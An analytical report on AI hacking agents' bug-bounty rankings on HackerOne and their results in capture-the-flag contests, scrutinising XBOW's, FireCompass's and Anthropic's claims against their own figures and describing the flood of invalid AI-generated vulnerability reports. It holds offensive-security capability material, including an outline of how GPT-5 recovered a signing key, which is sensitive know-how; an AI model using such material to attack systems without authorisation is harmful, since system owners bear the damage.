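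The new rule changed which accounts appear together but left the scoring largely alone. The points for bounties are the same as when HackerOne introduced reputation. The documentation gives no date for moving the seven points from repair to triage, so that change may have come before XBOW entered. In HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI*, Prins said the updated leaderboard would still put quality first through signal and impact. But the main board still ranks accounts by total reputation, so readers have to look up those two averages separately.

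The individual and collective boards both mix human and AI work. In a survey that HackerOne published with its annual report, 70% of researchers said they used AI tools in their work, so the individual board includes many people who work with AI. The collective board includes companies whose staff select and check what their agents find.

### What happened to XBOW's reports

XBOW published the outcomes of the reports it had filed by the time it reached first place in the United States ranking. FireCompass published the same kind of breakdown for April to June 2026, so the two agents are unusually easy to compare.

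| Outcome | XBOW, 2025 | FireCompass, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | 6 |
| Triaged | 303 | 13 |
| Duplicate | 208 | 58 |
| Informative | 209 | 49 |
| Not applicable | 36 | 6 |
| New or pending | 158 | 18 |
| Total | 1,044 | 150 |
| Accepted as new, share of decided reports | 49% | 14% |
| Accepted or duplicate, share of decided reports | 72% | 58% |

XBOW gives its total as nearly 1,060 reports but accounts for only 1,044 of them. Programmes had decided 886 of those and accepted 433 as new, real flaws. The final accepted share of the 1,044 could range from 41%, if programmes rejected all the undecided reports, to 57%, if they accepted them all.

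These counts contradict XBOW's statement in the same article that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners" and triaged as a real flaw that called for action. Programmes had marked 209 reports as requiring no action and 36 as not applicable, and had not yet judged 158. The article also mentions "thousands" of validated vulnerabilities, several times the number of reports it counts. NYU Tandon reports 285 vulnerabilities, which matches none of XBOW's totals.

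The corrected record is still respectable. HackerOne reported in an April 2026 press release that about 25% of findings submitted across its platform were confirmed as exploitable. XBOW's 49% is about twice that, and FireCompass's 14% is well below it. The comparison is rough because HackerOne may define a confirmed finding more strictly than "triaged or resolved".

Shinobi reports the highest acceptance rate of the three, with over 80% of its reports accepted and the rest marked as duplicates. This would mean that none were informative, rejected or undecided. The company gives percentages but not the number of reports. Staff chose which findings to file, so the rate depends on their selection as well as the agent's accuracy.

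Most of XBOW's accepted reports did not lead to a repair. According to the company, most of the 303 triaged reports went to VDPs that acknowledged the flaw but did not fix it. The 303 reports could have earned up to 2,121 points, compared with 910 for the 130 resolved ones. The exact number is unknown, partly because reports to one type of VDP, which HackerOne calls Essential, earn no points. Under HackerOne's original rule, none of the 303 would have earned points until the owners repaired the flaws.

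XBOW's signal must nevertheless have been high. The score excludes its 208 duplicates, its 209 informative reports and any reports it withdrew. XBOW says it withdrew most of the 36 reports marked not applicable. If so, at most 17 rejected reports would count against it. If only resolved reports count in its favour, its signal would be (130 × 7 − 17 × 5) / 147, or about 5.6 out of a maximum of 7. Including triaged reports raises this to about 6.5. XBOW could score this high even though programmes accepted fewer than half of the reports they had decided.

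### Duplicates and severity ratings as evidence

FireCompass argues that evaluators should count duplicates as successes, because a duplicate is "a correct finding that arrived second". Counted this way, 77 of its 150 reports described real flaws. The company concludes that waiting for human review limited its results more than lack of skill did, and that rivals were only minutes or hours ahead. However, it publishes no data on the delays.

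The argument is partly right. An agent loses credit when its report is a duplicate, but the report can still show that the agent found a genuine flaw without help. HackerOne accepts some of this reasoning in its separate *Hacker Milestone Rewards Program*, which offers prizes and software licences. The program awards points by severity, including for the first five duplicates of a flaw.

A report marked as a duplicate does not always describe a real flaw. HackerOne's rules allow a report to be marked as a duplicate of one closed as informative or not applicable, so two people can make the same mistake and the second report will still be labelled a duplicate. Programmes also use the label when one repair fixes several reported problems, and the same agent may have reported several of them. If the earlier report was public, the agent may have found that report instead of the flaw, just as a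 model may have seen the solution to an old CTF challenge. XBOW's share of real flaws among decided reports therefore lies between 49% and 72%, and FireCompass's between 14% and 58%, unless programmes also accepted invalid reports or wrongly dismissed real flaws as informative.

An agent that mostly finds flaws that others have already reported is competent, but it adds little to the owner's security. About three quarters of the flaws that FireCompass counts as genuine were duplicates, compared with about a third for XBOW.

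Severity counts can include reports that programmes had not accepted. XBOW writes that over 90 days programme owners classified its submissions as 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. That makes 885 ratings, but programmes had accepted only 433 of XBOW's reports in its whole time on the platform. Counting every duplicate as real raises the total to only 641, so more than 200 of the ratings must belong to reports that programmes had dismissed or not yet decided on. A report can carry a severity rating before the programme reaches a verdict, and HackerOne notes that the programme may still change the rating.

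The severity ratings thus describe what XBOW filed better than what owners confirmed. A third of the ratings were high or critical. According to HackerOne's press release, the usual share across its platform is 26% to 28%, and it rose to 32% by March 2026, so XBOW's reports had a fairly ordinary mix of severities.

FireCompass reports that 65 of its 101 rated reports were high or critical and presents this as proof that the findings were serious. But programmes accepted only 19 of its reports, so at least 46 of those 65 were duplicates, were judged to need no action, had failed review or were awaiting it.

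### Which company was first, and where

| Date | Company | Claim | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | XBOW | First in the United States | XBOW, confirmed by Prins |
| Second quarter of 2025, announced in August | XBOW | First worldwide | XBOW |
| 17 July 2026 | FireCompass | Third among US businesses for web applications, previous quarter | FireCompass |
| 10 August 2026 | Shinobi | First among businesses | Shinobi |
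| Third quarter of 2026 | Tenzai | First | Metz and SBS |

XBOW made two claims about its HackerOne ranking, and they are often confused. The first was that it topped the US leaderboard. Prins confirmed this for HackerOne and added that the board ranked accounts by reputation. Some reports left out the country. Jacobs, for example, wrote in *AI tool Xbow becomes first non-human to top ethical hacker leaderboard* that the company had risen to the top of "the HackerOne leaderboard". The second claim came in August, when Waisman wrote that XBOW had reached first place worldwide for the second quarter the week before. This claim rests on his word, although it would have been easy to expose as false while the board was public.

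The dates also show that a quarter's ranking can keep changing after the quarter has ended. Programmes may take weeks or months to triage a report, and HackerOne recalculates its boards daily. XBOW pointed out that it entered without a backlog of untriaged reports from earlier quarters, which established researchers would have had. An account's place in a quarter therefore depends partly on when its reports are triaged.

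Tenzai's first place came under the new rules. According to Metz, other entrants used technology from Anthropic and OpenAI. SBS does not specify whether Tenzai led the companies' board or one that included individuals. If it led the companies' board, it competed with Shinobi, which held first place there on 10 August, roughly halfway through the quarter. Without outcome counts from Tenzai, outsiders cannot calculate its rate of accepted reports as they can for XBOW.

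### How much skill a high rank shows

A high rank shows that real owners confirmed many of an agent's reports, which no static benchmark suite can show. It shows less clearly how hard the flaws were to find. Under HackerOne's rules, an agent with 25 confirmed reports to unpaid programmes earns 175 points, while a researcher who finds three flaws that each draw an exceptional bounty earns 171. An agent that can test thousands of sites in parallel has an obvious advantage under this system, and it loses no points for reports marked informative.

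The unpaid programmes add to this doubt because they probably attract less attention from professional bug hunters, so their systems may contain more easy flaws. Nobody has measured this for XBOW's targets. HackerOne's ranking can be limited to paid programmes, but XBOW's account does not give its position in that version. A confirmed flaw in an unpaid programme is still a useful finding, because attackers can exploit it whether or not the system's owner pays for reports. XBOW also cites harder work, including a previously unknown flaw in a remote-access product from the security company Palo Alto that affected more than 2,000 machines.

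Another objection is that agents excel at only a few kinds of flaw. In August 2025 Prins said that they did consistently well on flaws with predictable behaviour, such as cross-site scripting and flaws that let an outsider run commands on a server, but that individual researchers still found most of the high-impact flaws worldwide. He gave no figures, and HackerOne makes money by connecting companies with those researchers. But a program can confirm the effects of most of the flaws he listed, so his account fits what XBOW revealed about its validators.

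This objection has weakened since then. Access-control flaws made up the largest group in Shinobi's findings, and FireCompass's 2026 reports show a similar pattern. In the second quarter, FireCompass filed 35 reports in two categories of access-control flaw, 25 of leaked information, 19 of faulty configuration and six of the most common form of cross-site scripting. Programmes accepted few of these reports, though. Shinobi's evidence is stronger because of its claimed acceptance rate, but the company has not published its accepted reports by type of flaw.

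A company also competes with more resources than a person. XBOW had a team to build software that chose targets and to review findings, while most human researchers on the platform probably had no such help. The separate boards introduced in August 2025 solve much of this problem, but they do not make companies comparable with each other, because HackerOne's rankings are not adjusted for staff, computing power or the number of sites tested. A company with a weaker agent may finish first by testing ten times as many sites.

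XBOW published neither its computing costs nor its bounty earnings, which would help to settle the matter. Its earnings could be compared with those of other researchers on HackerOne. Red Hot Cyber's *100 bug researchers, $32 million! HackerOne* (2025) reports that the platform's researchers received $81 million in 12 months and that the top 100 received $32 million of it, an average of $320,000 each. XBOW's reputation score can't be used to estimate its earnings because HackerOne scales bounty points to each programme's usual payments.

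Over three months, FireCompass's budget of $5,000 a month came to about $790 for each of its 19 accepted reports. This figure is uncertain because the company's press release says the budget also covered human oversight, which its longer account leaves out. Neither document gives the bounties the reports earned.

From July 2026, Microsoft (2026) bases its annual list of most valuable researchers on the bounties it has awarded them, a change it says will align recognition with the severity of the flaws. An agent could not climb such a ranking by filing many reports to programmes that pay nothing. But money would be a poor basis for comparing accounts across HackerOne, because a minor flaw at a rich company may earn more than a serious one at a small company.

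### The cost to the people who read the reports

Triage staff have to read every report, including those that earn no points. For each report that programmes accepted from XBOW, they closed roughly one other as a duplicate, as informative or as not applicable. For each report they accepted from FireCompass, they closed about six others. This extra work hardly affects HackerOne's ranking, because its reputation system deducts almost nothing for these reports. Informative reports and most duplicates leave the total unchanged or raise it slightly.

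XBOW and FireCompass both checked findings before filing them, but many people who use AI to look for flaws do not. Prins wrote in 2025 that language models were producing more reports of flaws that did not exist, and that staff found these hard to tell from genuine ones. By March 2026 submissions to HackerOne had risen 76% in a year to a record, while the confirmed share stayed at about 25%. At those rates, a programme that used to receive 100 reports, 25 of them confirmed, would now receive 176, with 44 confirmed. Its staff would have to review 57 more unconfirmed reports to find 19 more real flaws. HackerOne published these figures to promote a new service that checks reports, but some of its customers and several other organisations have also acted on the problem.

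The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bounty programme on HackerOne at the end of January 2026. According to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, fake and AI-generated reports had overwhelmed the small team, and the developers blamed the incentive that bounties created. They still accept reports but no longer pay for them.

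On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products under its bounty programme for open-source software. In the announcement, quoted in TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program following ‘significant rise’ in AI submissions*, Google cited a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". It promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 but gave no date for reopening. The programme still accepts reports about its supply chain, meaning the ways outsiders could tamper with the software before it reaches users. According to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026), Google had warned in March of a surge in AI-generated reports, many describing imaginary or trivial flaws, during a year in which it also praised AI for finding real ones.

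Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program amid flood of invalid AI slop* reports that Intel suspended a programme that paid up to $100,000 per flaw, and that experts suspect AI-generated reports were the reason. Intel has not confirmed this.

The number of genuine flaws found has risen too. Tom's Hardware also reports that the maintainers of Linux called themselves "completely overwhelmed" after AI-assisted searches brought a record 2,000 vulnerabilities in one release. Microsoft's monthly security update repaired 79 flaws in March 2026 and 966 in September, according to TechRadar, which links the rise to Microsoft's use of Claude Mythos. These totals cover whole products and include flaws that the companies found themselves, but they suggest that a programme able to reject every false report would still have far more work than a year earlier.

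Node.js, a project that maintains software for running JavaScript outside a browser, kept its HackerOne programme open but restricted who may use it. According to *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026), the project received more than 30 reports between 15 December and 15 January, more than its security team could handle, so it began requiring a signal of at least 1.0. If an account's reports are all either accepted (seven points) or rejected as not applicable (minus five), a signal of 1.0 means that programmes accepted half of them.

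The threshold excludes people who file mostly worthless reports, whether or not they use AI. It does little to limit an established company's agent, since duplicates and informative reports do not lower signal. It is hardest on newcomers. HackerOne's *Signal Requirements* allows accounts below a programme's threshold a small number of trial reports, but on 19 February 2026 Node.js stopped accepting reports through HackerOne from researchers who had no signal. They now have to contact the project's security staff through a chat channel.

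## How AI teams did in Palisade Research's two contests

Contest organisers can admit AI agents without adding to anyone's workload, because capture-the-flag (CTF) answers, unlike bug-bounty reports, don't need a person to read them. They can also give agents and people the same new puzzles at the same time. Palisade Research did this twice in March 2025 on the practice platform Hack The Box. The best agent solved 19 of 20 challenges in the first contest and 20 of 62 in the second, which opened five days after the first closed. Most of the difference comes from the choice of puzzles, what each harness could do and how long the teams let their agents run.

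### Prizes for getting the most out of a model

Palisade's researchers had already seen on InterCode-CTF how much a better harness could raise a model's score. Petrov and Volkov give a second example from Meta's CyberSecEval 2 test suite. Meta reported that models succeeded on 5% of its buffer-overflow tasks, in which the attacker makes a program write past the end of its allotted memory, and on 24% of its advanced memory-corruption tasks. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws, modified the agent and reached 100% and 76% on the same tasks.

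An elicitation bounty is a prize for the outside team that gets the best performance from AI systems on the organiser's tasks. Teams bring their own models and harnesses. The best score is still a lower bound on what the models can do, but a mistake such as forgetting to give an agent a necessary tool hides a capability only if every team makes it.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tried a related scheme in late 2024. It offered to buy or license agent scaffolds (harnesses) so that its tests would not underestimate models. It also paid outsiders to write new evaluations, at an expected £100 to £200 per hour of development for each successful task. AISI's staff had to review every proposal, but the institute would get a harness it could reuse on the next model.

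Palisade paid teams according to their scoreboard rank, which requires no reviewers. It learned each team's score and, for some teams, a short description of the method. An evaluator who wants to rerun the best entry on a newer model depends on the team's cooperation, although the developers of the winning agent, CAI, published their code.

### AI vs. Humans

The first contest, AI vs. Humans, ran for 48 hours from 14 to 16 March with a prize pool of $7,500. Its 20 challenges covered cryptography and reverse engineering. Palisade wanted to make entry as easy as possible for AI teams, so it picked puzzles that players could download and solve without contacting another machine. None was harder than "Medium" on Hack The Box's scale, according to *CAI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the CAI agent's developers at the Spanish company Alias Robotics.

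Palisade used React&Plan, its agent from the InterCode-CTF work, to set the difficulty. It ran the agent on older puzzles of the same type and aimed for a level where the agent would solve about half. In the contest, React&Plan solved 14 of 20 puzzles, and four other agents each solved 19.

| Agent | Entered by | Preparation | Solved, of 20 | Rank among 403 registered teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
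| CAI | Alias Robotics | Custom harness, about 500 hours | 19 | 20 |
| Palisade Claude Code | Palisade | Anthropic's coding agent with a CTF prompt | 19 | 21 |
| FCT | A frontier AI laboratory | Not described by Palisade | 19 | 30 |
| Imperturbable | An individual | Two existing agents with new prompts, 17 hours | 19 | 33 |
| Cyagent | Researchers | Not described | 18 | 34 |
| Project S1ngularity | An individual | Not described | 14 | 65 |
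| Palisade React&Plan | Palisade | Harness from the InterCode-CTF work | 14 | 66 |

FCT appears to be Claude, since Anthropic reports the same rank and the same number of solves for its own entry.

Teams that solved the same number of challenges were ranked by speed. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) reports that 19 human teams solved all 20 challenges and so took the first 19 places. CAI, in 20th place, was therefore the fastest of the teams, human or AI, that solved exactly 19.

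The number of AI entries is less certain. Hack The Box and Anthropic both count eight, and Hack The Box credits five of them with 19 solves. Anthropic places Claude fourth among the AI teams, but FCT is third in Palisade's results, so Palisade's table seems to omit one strong entry. In its recruitment figures, Palisade counts three individuals who asked to take part but names only two, so the missing entry may be the third person's.

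All the agents missed the same challenge, which Anthropic says about 14% of participating human teams solved. Hack The Box guessed that it might have required inspecting a program's memory while the program ran, and claimed that AI coding agents cannot do this because they only read code. That is wrong for at least one entrant, CAI, which can run commands. Hack The Box also guessed that the challenge's author had scrambled the program too thoroughly for the agents to follow, but it confirmed neither explanation.

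### Speed against the best human teams

Petrov and Volkov also compared how quickly teams solved the challenges. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* describes their chart, which compares the median of the three best agents with the median of the ten best human teams. The two curves rise together and approach 20 solves in a little over two hours. CAI solved one challenge before any other team, four minutes ahead of a human team. Palisade was surprised that people could keep up and asked the fast human teams how they had done it. The teams credited their long experience as CTF players and familiarity with the standard techniques.

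This result is much more modest than the speed claims that CAI's developers drew from practice puzzles. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran CAI on 18 challenges from Hack The Box's library and compared its times with those of the first person to solve each one. CAI took under 42 minutes in total and the people took nearly ten days, which the paper presents as a 346-fold advantage. But three puzzles rated "Very easy" account for about 95% of the human total. CAI solved one of them in 19 seconds, while the first human took four days and 19 hours, probably because few people were racing to solve it. In a live contest everybody has a reason to hurry, and the best human teams were about as fast as the best agents.

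The comparison does not measure speed per person or per unit of computing power. Many of the top human teams had five members, though a team of two came second. A developer can also run several copies of an agent on different challenges at once, and the contest did not adjust for this.

### What 500 hours of harness work bought

CAI's developers spent about 500 hours on its harness, in which specialised agents can hand work to one another. James Lucassen, who entered Imperturbable, spent 17 hours. He used Claude Code and EnIGMA, an existing agent for CTFs, and rewrote their prompts several times. His changes mostly stopped the model from guessing flags that only sounded plausible, made it inspect the files before choosing a strategy, and pointed it to tools it could use more easily. Palisade's best entry was Claude Code with a prompt about CTFs. The three agents each solved 19 challenges.

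CAI captured its last flag 30 minutes before the next AI team, so its extra work may have made it faster. The contest could not show whether that work made it more skilled. Although nobody had seen the puzzles before, four agents solved all but one, which left too little room at the top to tell them apart.

The four leading agents may also have been less independent than they look. Claude Code normally runs Anthropic's models, and FCT appears to have been Claude. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found Claude 3.7 Sonnet the best of seven models in their tests and used it for their practice runs on Hack The Box, so CAI probably relied on it too. Petrov and Volkov do not list the models, and Hack The Box mentions OpenAI's o1 as well as Claude. If the leaders shared a model, the contest compared harnesses more than AI systems.

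The table gives only weak support to Petrov and Volkov's reading of the first contest as a sign of "the power of crowdsourcing". Palisade's own Claude Code entry solved as many challenges as the best outside team and ranked above four of the five outside entries in the table. An in-house test with a widely available tool would have produced nearly the same main result. The contest mainly corrected Palisade's forecast, which was based on an older harness.

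### Cyber Apocalypse

The second contest, Hack The Box's annual Cyber Apocalypse, was a harder test. The 2025 edition ran from 21 to 26 March. 8,129 teams registered, and 3,994 of them solved at least one challenge. There were 62 challenges in 11 categories, and some contained more than one flag, for a total of 77 flags. Palisade invited the AI teams from the first contest, but only CAI's developers came back. Palisade itself entered three agents, including one that used Aider, an open-source coding assistant.

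| Agent | Solved, of 62 | Rank among 8,129 registered teams |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | 20 | 859 |
| Palisade Claude Code | 5 | 2,496 |
| Palisade Aider | 3 | 2,953 |
| Palisade React&Plan | 2 | 3,199 |

Petrov and Volkov attribute Palisade's poor results to the harness. About two thirds of the challenges required interaction with a remote machine, which Palisade had not designed its harness to handle. In an offline puzzle, the player receives files that contain everything needed to work out the flag. In a remote one, as with the notes website, the flag typically sits on a server that the organisers control. The player has to connect to the server, send input, read the reply and decide what to send next. If the harness doesn't support this exchange, an agent can't get the flag even when it knows how to attack the server.

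The explanation accounts for only part of the drop. If two thirds of the challenges needed a remote machine, about 21 did not. Even if all five of Claude Code's solves came from those 21, it failed on roughly 16 puzzles that its harness supported. A week earlier, it had solved 19 of 20. Palisade had not chosen the new puzzles to suit agents, and they came from many more categories than the earlier 20. Petrov and Volkov do not report how long Palisade ran its agents.

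AI agents can also struggle to attack remote machines that their harness lets them reach. CAI beat the fastest human on 15 of the 18 self-contained practice challenges, but on only one of 11 practice "machines", which are complete systems that a player must break into in several steps. CAI needed about 27 hours for all 11, while the fastest people needed 16. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues consider the machines the more realistic benchmark because people compete harder on them.

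CAI finished 859th in Cyber Apocalypse partly because its developers switched it off after three hours, which Petrov and Volkov's paper doesn't mention. By then it had captured 30 flags and stood 22nd, but other teams played on for days and overtook it. The developers had also stopped CAI after three hours in AI vs. Humans, where it made little difference because only one challenge remained. In Cyber Apocalypse 42 challenges remained, and nobody knows how many of them CAI had attempted.

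A later contest gives some idea of how many more points CAI could have scored in the missing hours. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Neurogrid, a contest among AI teams, CAI had 10,517 points after 64 minutes, 20,842 after six hours and 33,917 after 43 hours. It must therefore have had between 31% and 61% of its final score after three hours. The comparison is loose, because by then the company had given CAI its own model, alias1, and had reworked the harness to run for days.

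CAI competed in the Dragos CTF of October 2025, a 48-hour contest about industrial control systems. It led after seven to eight hours but scored nothing after hour 20, and its developers stopped it at hour 24. By then it had solved 32 of 34 challenges, and it finished sixth. An early lead partly reflects which teams have started playing, and an agent can run out of puzzles it can solve.

CAI solved its 20 puzzles in three hours of work, so that count is a low estimate of what it could have done with the full time. The 50% time horizon of about one hour that Petrov and Volkov calculated from this contest may also be too low, because a puzzle that an agent never tried can look like a failure in the data.

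Even so, Cyber Apocalypse is better evidence for elicitation bounties than the contest Petrov and Volkov praise. Without CAI, Palisade's best result would have been five challenges out of 62, and a reader could have concluded that agents of early 2025 were nearly useless outside offline puzzles. CAI, an outside team with a more suitable harness, solved four times as many in three hours. But one team's result is weak evidence for a method that depends on many teams making different mistakes.

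### How autonomous the agents were

According to Petrov and Volkov, AI vs. Humans was the first event to publicly pit "fully autonomous AI agents" against experienced human teams in real time. CAI's developers describe their entry more cautiously, as a "mostly autonomous setup, with minimal human supervision". They do not say how often a person intervened or on which challenges.

CAI's harness lets an operator interrupt the agent at any moment with a keystroke, give it advice and have it continue. The developers call this central to the design and consider fully autonomous security systems premature. They also report that human intervention at strategic points improved success rates in their tests, especially on complex cryptography and reverse-engineering challenges. Those were the only two categories in AI vs. Humans, so even "minimal" supervision could have gained CAI a flag or saved it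 some minutes. CAI finished 30 minutes ahead of the next agent, and with one fewer solve it would have dropped at least three places.

The practice continued in later contests. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025), an account of the Dragos run, reports that humans only started the system, provided "minor intervention to guide the exercises" and analysed unsolved challenges afterwards. An agent that humans guide during a contest should not be called autonomous. On this evidence, CAI was not strictly an autonomous agent, though it was closer to one than to an AI-augmented team.

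The other entries are also hard to classify. Anthropic's researcher started a script and went back to moving house while Claude worked, which is good evidence that this entry was autonomous. For the rest there is only Palisade's general description. Petrov and Volkov don't mention any rule about human help or any check on it. A scoring page can verify a flag but not whether a person gave the agent a hint, so organisers who want to rank autonomous agents would need logs of each run.

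### Who entered and who stayed away

An elicitation bounty can only measure the teams that turn up. Petrov and Volkov published how they recruited for AI vs. Humans.

| Group | Invited | Accepted | Asked to join without an invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-ups that sell AI hacking tools | 9 | 0 | 1 (CAI) |
| Researchers who had published on hacking agents | 3 | 1 (Cyagent) | 0 |
| Frontier AI laboratories | 2 | 1 (FCT) | 0 |
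| Individuals | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Palisade had expected the start-ups to be the keenest to enter, since a good result would let them advertise that their agent had beaten a given share of human hackers. None of the nine accepted, and most did not reply. Petrov and Volkov suggest that these companies either had customers who needed no public proof or preferred other credentials, such as a high rank in bug-bounty programmes. XBOW, which reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking three months later, fits the second description, but the paper does not name the nine. A start-up also risked being publicly ranked below hundreds of amateurs.

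The absences probably make the contest's best score too low as an estimate of what agents could do in March 2025. Companies whose whole business was automated hacking had presumably done more to get the best out of AI models than an individual with 17 hours to spare. But the typical score of the agents that did enter makes agents look better than they were. Hack The Box concluded that "most AI agents" solved 95% of the problems, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues concluded that AI teams were more consistent than human ones. Both conclusions come from comparing a handful of volunteers, who had prepared their agents for such puzzles, with a large field of people of all skill levels.

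Money may explain some of the reluctance. CAI won $750 for placing first among the AI teams, or $1.50 for each of the about 500 hours spent on its harness. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues value a human security tester's time at about $48.50 an hour, which would put the cost of the harness at about $24,000. Alias Robotics built CAI as a general tool and would have paid for it without the contest. Petrov and Volkov stress that AI teams saturated AI vs. Humans "for a prize pool of only $7500", but others had already financed the work behind those entries. A bounty on a task for which no company already has a harness would need to be much larger.

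Petrov and Volkov recommend that governments and research agencies fund AI tracks at some of the hundreds of CTFs held every year, and expect established tracks to need little support after that. A later contest, Neurogrid, makes this somewhat plausible. It offered a top prize of $50,000 and drew 155 AI teams, though eight months of better models and wider interest may have contributed as much to the larger field as the money did. CAI won with 41 of 45 flags.

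### What Palisade did next

Palisade does not seem to have organised another contest in 2025. In November of that year, AI vs. Humans was its only event on CTFtime, a website that lists CTFs and ranks teams. CTFtime gave the contest a weight of zero, so teams could not earn world ranking points from it, although some members of highly ranked teams played anyway.

In *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Palisade researchers Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) instead entered a model in three live contests run by other people. They pasted the challenges into ChatGPT or gave them to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. ChatGPT sometimes produced a wrong solution, which it corrected after a researcher showed it the error message.

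| Contest | CTFtime weight | GPT-5's rank |
|---|---|---|
| ASIS CTF qualifier | 96.29 | 25th of 368 teams |
| corCTF | 82.00 | 49th of 474 teams |
| snakeCTF qualifier | 36.65 | 43rd of 518 teams |

GPT-5 solved ten challenges across the three contests, so each rank is based on about three solves. One of these challenges, in the ASIS qualifier, involved a faulty scheme for signing messages. The player received 19 signed messages and the scheme's source code and had to recover the 21,481-bit secret key. The scheme hid each bit of the key behind random noise, but the noise flipped a bit only 42% of the time instead of half the time. GPT-5 combined the messages to get 760 noisy copies of every key bit. About 319 of the 760 copies will be 1 if the true bit is 0, and about 441 will be 1 if it is 1. If the copies are independent, chance would normally move these counts by only about 14, so counting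 the 1s reveals the key.

GPT-5 Pro solved this puzzle in 35 minutes with two requests. The fastest human team took 25 minutes, and 32 of the 368 teams solved it. Finding the bias took several steps of algebra.

This exercise was almost the opposite of an elicitation bounty, because it had one team, one model and hardly any harness. Reworr and colleagues wanted to show what anyone with a ChatGPT subscription could do. A plain prompt suits that purpose but is a poor way to find the limit of the model's ability. Readers also can't compare the ranks directly with those from March, because the contests, the model and the amount of human help had all changed.

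## Developers who entered their own models in human contests

Palisade's researchers entered another company's model, GPT-5, in contests that other people ran. Some developers have entered their own systems in such contests. They know their models well and can run many copies at once, but they also profit from a good result and can see the score before deciding whether to publish it. Anthropic entered Claude in seven contests in 2025 and published two complete failures along with its successes. In March 2026 Tenzai claimed a top-1% ranking on six hacking platforms. In July an agent came 18th in the final of Codegate, a leading South Korean contest whose organisers had helped build the agent.

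### Claude's seven contests

The results come from Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025). The last column divides Claude's place by the number of teams, so a lower figure is better.

| Event | Field | Solved | Place | Place as share of field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDC Western qualifier (defence) | 28 teams | Not scored by challenges | 10th | 36% |
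| PicoCTF | 10,460 teams, in a contest for high-school students | 32 of 41 | 297th | 3% |
| AI vs. Humans | 161 teams, 8 of them AI | 19 of 20 | 30th | 19% |
| CCDC Western regional (defence) | 9 teams | Not scored by challenges | 6th | 67% |
| PlaidCTF | Expert level, number not given | 0 | None given | – |
| DEF CON CTF qualifier | Expert level, number not given | 0 | None given | – |
| Airbnb's contest | About 180 invited teams from technology companies | 15 of 30 | 39th | 22% |

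Anthropic writes that Claude often placed in the top 25%, which it did in three of the seven contests. An average over the seven would mean little, because they ranged from a school contest to one of the hardest in the world. Claude missed only one of the 20 challenges in AI vs. Humans, but at PlaidCTF, 19 days after that contest ended, it solved none "despite numerous attempts". The difference was most likely due to the puzzles, since Palisade had chosen those in AI vs. Humans to suit AI agents and included none harder than "Medium".

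Claude solved no challenges at PlaidCTF, and neither did about 70% of the teams. Its score of zero does not show whether it came close to a solution or never found a place to start. A contest that is far too hard gives evaluators as little information as a saturated one. Because of this result, Anthropic expected Claude to fail at the DEF CON qualifier a week later, and it did.

The percentages also depend on which teams the developer counts. Claude placed in the top 3% of all 10,460 PicoCTF teams, but in the top 5% of the 6,533 that solved at least one challenge. For AI vs. Humans, Anthropic counts 161 teams, which puts Claude in the top 19%. Palisade counted 403 registered teams, which would put Claude in the top 8%.

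In Airbnb's contest, Anthropic's Claude solved 13 of the 30 challenges in the first hour and ranked fourth out of about 180. Over the next two days it solved only two more and fell to 39th, while teams of up to five people kept working. Its rank therefore depended on how long the contest ran. CAI also took an early lead in the Dragos contest and then went hours without scoring. Agents of 2025 quickly solved the challenges within their reach, then made almost no progress on the rest, however long they ran.

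### What happened during the runs

Claude placed 30th in AI vs. Humans, where the ranking depended partly on speed. Its run began 32 minutes late because the researcher responsible for starting it was moving house. Anthropic recalculated the result as if Claude had started on time and put it 22nd of 161 teams and first of the eight AI teams.

Those two placings do not fit Palisade's results, in which CAI came 20th and Palisade's own Claude Code entry 21st. A team in 22nd place would have been third among the AI teams at best. CAI also finished 30 minutes before the next AI team, so starting 32 minutes earlier would barely have let Claude catch it. The correction adjusts only Claude's start time, though other teams may well have started late too. The more solid finding is that Claude, timed from its own start, kept pace with the fastest human team for about 17 minutes. Several copies of Claude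 worked on different challenges at once, and Anthropic suggests that one copy for each of the 20 challenges might have been faster.

Anthropic's staff changed their method during PicoCTF. Claude's score rose most slowly while a researcher typed information about each challenge into Claude's ordinary chat website and discussed the solution with it. It rose much faster when the staff gave Claude a machine running Kali Linux, a free operating system that includes the standard penetration testing tools. This agrees with Palisade's InterCode-CTF results but is weaker evidence, because some challenges were already gone when the staff switched, so Claude faced a different set under each method.

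The switch also makes it unclear how many of Claude's solves were autonomous. Claude worked by itself in AI vs. Humans, but some of the 32 PicoCTF solves may have come from the chat sessions, in which a person relayed the material and took part in the reasoning. Anthropic does not give separate counts.

A contest score measures a model together with its staff's skill and luck during the event. Anthropic argues that a contest forces "an honest snapshot" of a model, because a few days are too short to update it. The model does stay fixed, but staff could still change prompts and tools during a contest, and the change of tools at PicoCTF seems to have mattered a great deal.

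### The collegiate defence contests

In the two CCDC events, unlike the other five, the organisers' attackers could adapt to each team's defences. The qualifier lasted eight hours and the regional contest 16 hours over two days.

Claude worked only through a text terminal. In the qualifier, the staff accidentally gave it an outdated version of the tool for running commands. For the regional they supplied a better one, with a display closer to what a person would see. They also divided the work among copies of Claude with set roles, such as closing off the network's weak points in advance and responding to break-ins. Anthropic reports that with these roles Claude kept its services running through attacks that did more damage to the human teams' services. It still came sixth of nine, and Anthropic does not break down the score, so outsiders cannot tell where it lost points.

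Running for many hours caused a different problem. A long contest produces far more text than a model can take in at once, a limit called its context window. The staff therefore told Claude to write a summary of its progress to a file when it neared the limit, and to continue from that summary. This generally worked well but failed in two odd ways.

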